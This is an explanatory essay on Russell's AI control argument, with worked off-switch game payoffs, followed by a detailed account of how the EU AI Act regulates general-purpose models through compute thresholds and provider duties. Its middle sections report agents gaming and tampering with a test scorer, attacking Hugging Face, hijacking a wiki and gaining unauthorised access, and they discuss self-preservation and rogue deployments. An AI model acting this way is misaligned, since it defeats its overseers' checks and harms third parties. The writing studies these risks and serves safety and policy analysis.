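Nobody has to program such a machine to protect itself, because staying switched on is a useful step towards most goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) credits this point to Stephen Omohundro and also quotes the shorter version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", from Russell, who co-wrote the paper.

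Russell compares the problem to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two. People have a similar second chance with ordinary software because they can switch it off and try again. They might not have one with a machine that could anticipate and block the attempt.

A very capable machine would probably understand what people meant, and current language models could already guess that the importer doesn't want to cheat his customers. But a system can understand what people want without trying to provide it, as a swindler does with his victims. Whether it acts on that understanding depends on how its developers trained it, and more ability doesn't by itself make it more likely to.

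### Why a superhuman chess program is safe

Chess programs have been better than any human since the 1990s, and nobody has lost control of one. Russell's explanation is that the standard model works when people can fully specify what they want within the machine's "scope of action". The rules of chess define winning exactly, and the program can only choose legal moves. It would win more games if it could bribe its opponents or stop its owner from unplugging the computer, but it can do neither, so making it much stronger would only improve its moves.

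An assistant with access to email, a bank account and the web can affect almost everything its owner cares about, so the owner's instructions would have to cover almost everything. It also has many more ways than a narrow system to stop people from correcting it. A general system of modest ability has the same opportunities, but would probably use them clumsily enough for people to notice. The control problem is therefore most serious when a system can act in many areas and is more capable than the people supervising it.

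Scope of action and generality are not quite the same, and the risk depends on what people connect a model to as well as on the model itself. A program that runs a national power grid does only one task, but could harm millions of people by doing it badly. People can also limit what a very general model can do. A model that can only send mathematical proofs to a checking program may be superhuman at mathematics and still have little opportunity to do damage.

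### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, a machine would try to satisfy people's preferences without being certain what they are, and would learn about them from what people say and do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simple game to show why such a machine might let people switch it off.

Suppose the importer's assistant is considering changing to a cheaper courier. It estimates a 60% chance that he would welcome the change, making it worth +10 to him, and a 40% chance that he would hate it, perhaps because an old friend runs the present firm, making it worth −20. The assistant can make the change without asking, switch itself off, or propose the change and let him decide whether to switch the assistant off. He knows what he prefers, so he would allow a good change and stop a bad one.

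| Assistant's choice | If he would welcome it (60%) | If he would hate it (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the owner | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 |

An assistant whose goal is to do what is best for its owner will therefore defer to him, even though he may switch it off, because his decision gives it information it lacks. If he switches it off, it learns that its plan was bad, so stopping is consistent with its goal.

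Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a human who always decides correctly. Deferring is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, even if one is much more likely. If the assistant assigned a 90% probability to his welcoming the new courier, acting without asking would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and deferring would be worth 9.

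A machine with the fixed objective of cutting delivery costs would already count a switch to a cheaper courier as an improvement, so asking permission could only lead to delay or refusal.

### Where the result fails

The assistant gains from asking the owner only if it is uncertain whether the change is good. If it is sure that the change is worth +10, his answer gives it no new information. Asking still does no harm if he always decides correctly, but if he refuses one good proposal in 20, deferring to him is worth only 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The assistant then does better by making the change without asking.

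The result can also fail when the machine is uncertain, if the human makes mistakes. If the owner in the earlier example makes the right decision only 80% of the time, deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8 to the assistant that is 90% confident, slightly less than the 7 it gets from acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

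This is a serious problem for a remedy meant for superhuman machines. As a system gets better at judging consequences, an adult's decision to stop it becomes more like the toddler's. People would still know things about their own wishes that the machine didn't, but they might be unable to tell whether a complicated plan would satisfy them. They would also be most likely to misjudge the plans that only a superhuman system could devise.

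The game also assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, with other sources, a machine might disable the switch, study the evidence, and decide for itself. That might turn out well if it drew the right conclusions. But if it started with wrong assumptions about people, it could become confident in a mistake when nobody could stop it any longer.

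Developers also can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of possible actions, so it should be particularly bad for general-purpose systems. Companies would also be tempted to sell assistants that interrupt their customers less.

Russell lists further difficulties. People's actions are a poor guide to their preferences, as when a chess player loses by mistake and a machine infers that he wanted to lose. Different people want different things. Preferences also change, so a machine might gradually shape them to make them easier to satisfy. Even if researchers solved these problems, someone could still build a machine without the safeguards. Russell is not optimistic about preventing that, given how poorly the world has dealt with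 malicious software.

The off-switch game therefore shows that obedience and intelligence are compatible under certain conditions. It doesn't show how to create those conditions in a large neural network. Russell says researchers would have to rebuild every area of AI without assuming a known objective.

### Trained models may not have fixed objectives

Russell's first premise is the easiest to dispute. Nobody writes a goal into a language model the way a programmer writes checkmate into a chess program. A trained model may have no single goal, and its behaviour can change completely with the prompt. If so, the control argument is about a type of machine that the leading companies aren't building.

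However, a system can be dangerous without having one permanent objective, as long as it pursues each task persistently and treats people's rules as obstacles. Reinforcement learning can encourage this because it rewards success, and the measure of success is rarely perfect. Training also makes a bad objective harder to detect than in Russell's version, because developers have to infer a trained model's goals from its behavior instead of reading an objective that a programmer wrote down.

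An incident in July 2026 is good evidence for the weaker premise. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack. The aim they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

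OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents pursued a passing score. This is the gap between intended and actual objectives that Russell describes, and it required neither consciousness nor hostility. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that calling such agents "rogue" unhelpfully treats them as people. That is a fair criticism of the word, but the argument here depends only on what the agents did and what their training and instructions led them to aim for.

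Other details fit the argument less well. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, so they were not putting their own survival first. This is consistent with Omohundro's reasoning, which treats survival only as a means to an end, but it is a reason not to assume that every capable agent will resist being switched off. Greenblatt also reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

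The investigation was also narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week, according to the scope statement reprinted in beSpacific's post on the investigation (2026). Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked. Agents in a hacking test may also be more inclined to hack than agents doing the importer's accounts. And investigators could still reconstruct what had happened from about 1,300 transcripts, whereas much more capable agents might not leave such a readable record.

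A break-in by an AI agent is not always evidence of a faulty objective. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. It is hard to say how much the false information contributed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the cause was the misconfiguration and not misaligned goals, then retreated from that statement.

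### Intelligence may not bring power

Another objection is that power depends on money, legal authority, allies and control over physical things, and the cleverest people rarely have the most of these. A highly intelligent system on an isolated computer might have none of them. Russell starts from the observation that human intelligence gives our species power over other species. But gaining that power took large groups of people, with tools and knowledge built up over many generations.

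An AI system that runs as thousands of copies may be closer to an organisation than to a lone genius. People are also giving agents money, passwords and control of computers, since an assistant without them can't do much useful work. Agents can sometimes obtain access that nobody gave them. Moody describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and edited it under a name almost identical to an administrator's.

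Agents inside AI companies may already be able to take the first step towards independent power. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. Keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down would be much harder, and taking over a country would be harder still.

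A system needs access as well as ability to cause harm, which is a good reason to restrict what agents can reach. This is less reassuring in the long term, because the more able a system is, the more its owner gains by giving it access.

### Low risk because of limited ability

A system could be safe only because it isn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR thinks this is largely the case for Anthropic's models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims first that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things undetected. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably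 limit the damage from some other kinds of misalignment.

METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

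How long a low risk rating lasts depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, a stronger model trained the same way might be safe too, but if it is safe because it is weak, the next model needs a new argument for its safety. At the growth rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. Time horizons don't measure the ability to evade detection, but it would be surprising if that ability did not improve while others grew so fast.

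METR reached a similar judgement about the risk from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Developers don't yet have good evidence that stronger models won't have bad aims, though none of this shows that they will. Such evidence will matter more as models become more capable, because the limits on what they can do will provide less protection.

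### Replacement without disobedience

Russell worries that even if researchers solve the control problem completely, machines could end up running civilisation while people gradually lose the ability to run it themselves, as in E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. Machines that acted in people's long-term interests might refuse to do some things for them. But people may prefer to build machines that are slightly more helpful than they should be, because effort is tiring.

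*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends this worry from individuals to institutions. It argues that even incremental progress in AI, without hostile machines, could erode human influence over society's main systems, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe.

Employers and governments pay attention to people partly because they need them. If the importer's assistant handles returns for $2 an hour, he has little reason to pay a clerk $20. When machines took over weaving, people could move to jobs that the machines couldn't do, but a general-purpose system in the strong sense could also learn the clerk's next job, perhaps before she did. Governments have depended on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and might become less responsive to citizens whose work they no longer needed.

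AI that matched human ability could replace many people by being cheaper, and AI that exceeded it would also remove much of the reason to keep a person in charge. If an importer's AI assistant makes better decisions than he does, his checks mostly add delay and mistakes, and a rival who stops checking can offer faster refunds. Each firm might hand over its decisions for sensible reasons, even though none wants a world in which people decide very little.

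An off switch offers little protection here. The importer could turn off his assistant, but if he had no clerks left, his returns would pile up. A country that relied on machines for its food and electricity would face the same problem on a much larger scale.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to the loss of paid work and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. No single system or event causes this outcome, so testing each model before release wouldn't prevent it. The paper concludes that much of the prevention would have to come after release, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

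There are good reasons to doubt that replacement would go this far. People still pay to watch humans play chess, and many would probably want a human teacher or nurse even if a machine were better. Losing a job also doesn't have to mean losing income or political power, since pensioners vote and own property without working. The reply is that pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, so their position is weak evidence of how secure those rights would be if hardly anyone worked.

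The scenario also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios combine a slow loss of human power with uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while machines were still poor at physical work, people would keep a large share of jobs and have more time to choose which decisions they never want to hand over.

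## Why and how does European law treat general-purpose AI models separately?

The European Union's AI Act began as a product-safety law, which regulates an AI system according to the purpose its provider states. A general-purpose model has no specific purpose, so lawmakers spent nearly three years writing separate rules for it. The category they created covers the weak sense of general-purpose AI. In practice, the main test is how much computation was used to train a model. The legal definition doesn't include how quickly a model learns or how it compares with people.

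### A law built on intended purpose

Safety inspectors judge most products by the use their makers intend. A stepladder has to hold someone changing a light bulb, but it doesn't have to work as a bridge between two roofs.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, applied this approach to AI in its April 2021 draft. The draft had four levels of risk, from unacceptable to low, and a system's level depended largely on its intended purpose. A program for screening job applicants was high-risk, so its provider would have to manage its risks, document it and show that it met the rules before selling it. The provider of a spam filter would have almost no duties.

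The final Act keeps this structure. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Regulators can find that use in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documents.

Suppose the furniture importer buys an assistant to handle returns, which involves few legal duties. He later asks it to rank applicants for a warehouse job, which is a high-risk use. The software is the same, but his request has changed its legal position. The developer of the underlying model declared neither purpose. It could accurately describe the model as a tool for answering questions and completing tasks, which doesn't correspond to any level of risk.

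If the law based duties only on intended purpose, the developer would have almost none, and the importer would have to vouch for a model without having seen its training data. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider foreseeable misuse, but this helps little because the Act defines misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, so the term has no clear meaning for a model without one.

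Under Article 25 of the final Act, a company that uses a lower-risk system for a high-risk purpose takes on a provider's duties. The importer could therefore take on these duties by using a system to rank applicants, but he could fulfil them only if the developer told him enough about the model. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), one reason for the separate rules is that companies that build on a model need to understand it, both to make their products work and to meet their own obligations.

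### From the 2021 draft to the final Act

In late 2021, Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. It proposed defining general-purpose AI as systems that perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising images, answering questions and translating. The proposal mostly exempted the developers of these systems, because putting such a system on the market wouldn't by itself bring it under the Act. Whoever later gave the system a specific purpose would take on the duties.

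The French presidency took the opposite approach in 2022. It added that people may use these systems in many contexts and build them into many other systems. It also wanted developers to meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use their systems for high-risk purposes, unless the developers' instructions ruled out all such uses. The Council kept much of the French approach in its December 2022 position, but left the Commission to work out later how the requirements would apply.

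Both solutions had flaws. The Slovenian text placed the burden on the companies that knew least about the model. Under the French text, developers had to meet requirements written for particular products, but could avoid them with a disclaimer.

Both definitions were also too broad. They covered a program that only recognises images, because it performs a "generally applicable function" and hospitals, shops and car makers can all use it. But such a program does only one job, so an inspector can test it at that job. The number of industries that use a system is therefore a poor measure of how many different things it can do.

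In 2022 and 2023, a group of researchers proposed basing the definition on tasks instead. A system would be general-purpose if it could perform, or be adapted to perform, a range of distinct tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. The developer of a fixed-purpose system chooses its tasks before training it, whereas people choose a general-purpose system's tasks afterwards. GPT-3 qualifies because OpenAI trained it to predict the next word, and people later adapted it to translate and write code. A voice assistant made of several separate programs, each trained for one job, doesn't qualify, however many jobs it can do.

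This definition covers exactly the systems that can't be regulated by their intended purpose, since a developer can't list tasks it didn't train for. It would be harder to apply today because developers deliberately train models on coding, mathematics and many other tasks, so a regulator would need detailed training records to tell which abilities came without specific training. The distinction might also matter little for safety, since a model that can do a thousand jobs is equally hard to test whether its developer trained it for all of them or only half.

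ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the issue much more urgent. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 included a definition of general-purpose AI systems close to the researchers' proposal. It also gave developers of foundation models separate duties, such as reducing foreseeable risks and documenting their models, which applied regardless of how customers used the models.

In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They also worried about burdening European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

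Their argument works well for harms that depend on a particular use, such as unfair hiring, but less well for a fault in the model itself. Such a fault can affect hundreds of products at once, and the companies selling those products usually can't find or repair it.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, and developers of the most advanced models would have heavier ones. A code of practice would supply the details. This kept part of what the three governments wanted, but the duties would be binding and backed by fines. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

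### The legal definitions

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider places it on the market. Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of systems or applications. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data through self-supervision, the pretraining method of learning from unlabelled data, but only as a typical case. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

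Three more definitions build on it:

- Under Article 3(64), "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- Under Article 3(65), a "systemic risk" is specific to such capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The effect can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
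- Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI *system* is one based on a general-purpose model that can serve a variety of purposes. The model behind the importer's assistant is general-purpose, but the assistant itself might not be if it can only process returns.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread use, but in the Act the term refers to what the most advanced models can do and how far the harm could spread.

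The European definition leaves out two parts of Russell's. A model doesn't have to learn quickly, or at all, after its provider releases it, and it must be competent but need not perform as well as a person. "High-impact capabilities" are defined only relative to other models, so the best models would qualify even if every model were mediocre.

These omissions make the category easier to apply to products already on sale, but the law doesn't distinguish those products from a system that could learn any human job within a week. Both could be general-purpose models with systemic risk, and their providers would have the same duties. The definition might even fit the fast learner slightly less well than a chatbot. A system that knew little on delivery but could learn almost anything would not yet be "performing" a wide range of tasks, so its provider could argue that it fell outside the definition.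 A regulator could reasonably answer that a system that can learn a task is capable of performing it.

Learning does appear in Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. In Osborne Clarke's text, the list includes the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the computing used in training, the number of users, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". Adaptability is the closest the Act comes to Russell's idea, but it is one consideration among many, with no required speed or level. Most models will reach the systemic-risk category by another route.

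### Turning generality into a number

A company can't easily tell whether its model displays "significant generality". The European Commission concluded that it couldn't write a precise list of tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to perform, because such models have too many different uses. Under its guidelines, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text.

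For many language models, developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take:

6 × 1 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^22 FLOP

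That is just below the threshold, which the model would cross at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The Commission allows estimates a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold, anywhere from 6.3 × 10^22 to 11.7 × 10^22.

A model with more parameters doesn't always take more compute to train. The guidelines give examples of real models, without naming them. One has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another exceeds the threshold with 600 million parameters because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

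Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image generator in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours. At 50% of a maximum speed of 300 trillion operations per second, that comes to 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

The indicator doesn't replace the definition. A model that exceeds the threshold but does only a narrow set of tasks isn't general-purpose, and an unusually capable model below it can be. The guidelines give these examples:

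| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes, because it generates text | No, the tasks are too narrow |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No, because of its output | No |
| Generates text but has few abilities | 10^22 | No, because of its compute | No |

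The exception is necessary because a model can generate text without being general. The transcription model, for example, generates only the text that someone has just spoken. Compute alone doesn't measure generality either, since the chess model has the same training compute as the general text model.

The Commission included the type of output in its indicator because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so supports a wider range of tasks than any other output. The rule is sensible for current products but can miss other kinds of generality. AlphaFold 3, which the 2026 international safety report treats as general-purpose, doesn't generate language. A robot-control model that could do a hundred household jobs would also not meet the indicator if it produced only movements. The Commission could still classify such a model as general-purpose, but only as an exception.

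The threshold was a compromise between covering too many models and too few. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission first suggested 10^22 FLOP and then raised it tenfold, to 10^23. The guidelines explain that some of the smaller models on which the first figure was based came from universities and non-profit groups that trained them only for research. Even the higher threshold covers many models. When the guidelines came out in July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much compute and another 126 that might have been.

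### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act itself sets the threshold for the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 111 billion parameters to reach 10^25 FLOP.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start. The notice may therefore be due before the model exists. This is an advantage over a threshold based on test results, which cannot be applied until there is a model to test.

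The provider can argue that its model is an exception, for instance because the model scores far below the best models on benchmarks. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not grounds for an exception, because the Commission considers a dangerous ability a systemic risk even when a safeguard restrains it, and expects the provider to keep checking whether the safeguard works. The Commission does take safeguards into account when it assesses whether the provider has reduced the risk.

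The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's effect on the EU market. The Act presumes this effect to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

### When a customer modifies a model

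The importer might fine-tune a model on his old returns. If that made him the provider of a new general-purpose model, he would need a copyright policy and technical documentation, which would be unreasonable for a furniture business. The European Commission therefore treats customers who modify a model as providers only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

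Suppose the original model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for a modification is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the importer fine-tunes the model once on 3,000 past claims of 1,000 tokens each, he uses 6 × 70 billion × 3 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. He would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

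Customers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it instead use a third of the relevant fixed threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. Anyone whose modification of a systemic-risk model passes the test becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission. For other models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

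The one-third rule protects small businesses well but is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. For example, fine-tuning a model to sound warmer takes very little compute but can make its answers much less safe. Someone could probably weaken a model's safeguards with as little compute. The Commission could apply its underlying test of significant change in such cases, but a company that relied on the one-third rule would assume it had no duties. The guidelines acknowledge that few current modifications reach a third and describe the rule as mainly forward-looking.

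### How well compute represents capability

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. It promises to keep looking for alternatives and may use benchmarks in future.

The threshold also becomes less accurate over time unless the Commission updates it, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models but presumes them from a fixed amount of training compute. If the efficiency of algorithms triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 could be matched two years later by one trained with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, the best models keep improving, so some models above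 10^25 FLOP are no longer close to the most advanced.

Training compute also does not reflect a model's token limit, tools or other added software, all of which can greatly change what the model accomplishes after release.

Another gap comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission's rules count the computing used to generate private training data for the small model, including data the developer later discards, but not the computing used to train the large model. Much of the small model's ability comes from that earlier training, so a distilled model could be far more capable than one would expect from its official compute.

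Outsiders can't easily check the figures either. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Russell, have asked EU leaders in an open letter to build the EU's capacity to verify claims about compute and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about their own models.

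These objections are strong against using compute as the only test but weaker against using it as a first filter. Providers of weak models above the threshold can ask for an exemption, and the Commission can designate strong models below it. Both corrections depend on the Commission having good information and good criteria. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities but ranked the systemic-risk criteria lower. That order is unfortunate because even a better threshold would miss dangerous models trained with little compute. The threshold was still 10^25 after the July 2026 amendments.

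### What providers have to do

Article 53 gives all providers of general-purpose models four main duties:

- They must keep technical documentation for regulators, including how they trained and tested the model, how much computing they used and how much energy it consumed.
- They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
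- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The provider's technical documentation must also describe "the tasks that the model is intended to perform", though intended purpose no longer determines whether the rules apply.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the first two duties, since anyone can inspect and modify such a model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, because published parameters don't reveal what data the developer used. The European Commission doesn't count a licence as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

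Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties under Article 55. They must test their models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the models misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, including when the model itself copies them out.

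These duties last throughout the model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pretraining run. This suits general-purpose models better than a single inspection before sale would, because their abilities can change after release. The provider must keep assessing the model, though this doesn't solve the problem of testing an open-ended set of uses.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way, and can expect more requests for information. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

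Several of the systemic risks would make little sense for a fixed-purpose product. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Russell's argument centres on loss of control, which he associates with the strong sense of general-purpose AI. The law covers this risk even though its definition of general-purpose AI requires only the weak sense. In practice, providers of systemic-risk models have to look for early signs of loss of control in existing models, before anyone builds a superhuman one.

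### The July 2026 amendments

The EU amended the Act on July 8, 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the rules. The amendment kept the definition of a general-purpose model, the 10^25 threshold and the main duties in Articles 53 and 55. The biggest delay affects rules based on how a system is used. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the requirements for certain high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products in August 2028.

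The 2021 draft was mainly about high-risk uses and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but because of the delay, the rules for models now apply first. The importer's supplier already has to document its model, while most of the duties for ranking applicants, a high-risk use, don't start until December 2027.

The amendments also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such material. It can also break the rule if the system's design or abilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The second condition is necessary because a general image generator can produce the same images as an app built for the purpose. Lawmakers can therefore cover systems that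 lack an intended purpose in a rule about one specific harm, without using the general-purpose category.

### Enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't penalise anyone for ignoring them until its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

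The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, can now demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require changes or a recall. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as meant to be used in escalating order. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

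The European Commission's AI Office has modest resources. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The office still prefers to hold technical discussions with providers first, which is probably realistic for a team of that size.

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

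The requests covered both levels of the law. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, how they comply with copyright rules.

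The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that these requests come before any formal investigation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to reply.

By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's safety incidents. According to a news report summarised by Uuk, it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Under a law based only on intended purpose, the Commission would have had little reason to ask, because breaking into another company's computers is not the intended purpose of any model on sale.

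### Models that companies keep to themselves

The Act regulates models that providers place on the EU market. A company might use its most capable model only internally, to do research, write code or help train the next one. Whether the law covers such a model is open to dispute.

The Act's wording gives some grounds for leaving out a model that a company uses only internally. Article 3(10) describes making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, and such a company isn't obviously supplying it to anyone. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer could argue that a model it uses only to design other models is still part of its research.

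The European Commission takes a broader view. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's chatbot might well be essential to providing the chatbot. The Act's wording gives this view some support, since Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use.

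The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. If the provider sells one version and keeps a more powerful one for its staff, the duties would therefore cover both. It is harder to say whether they cover a model from a separate pretraining run that no customer ever uses.

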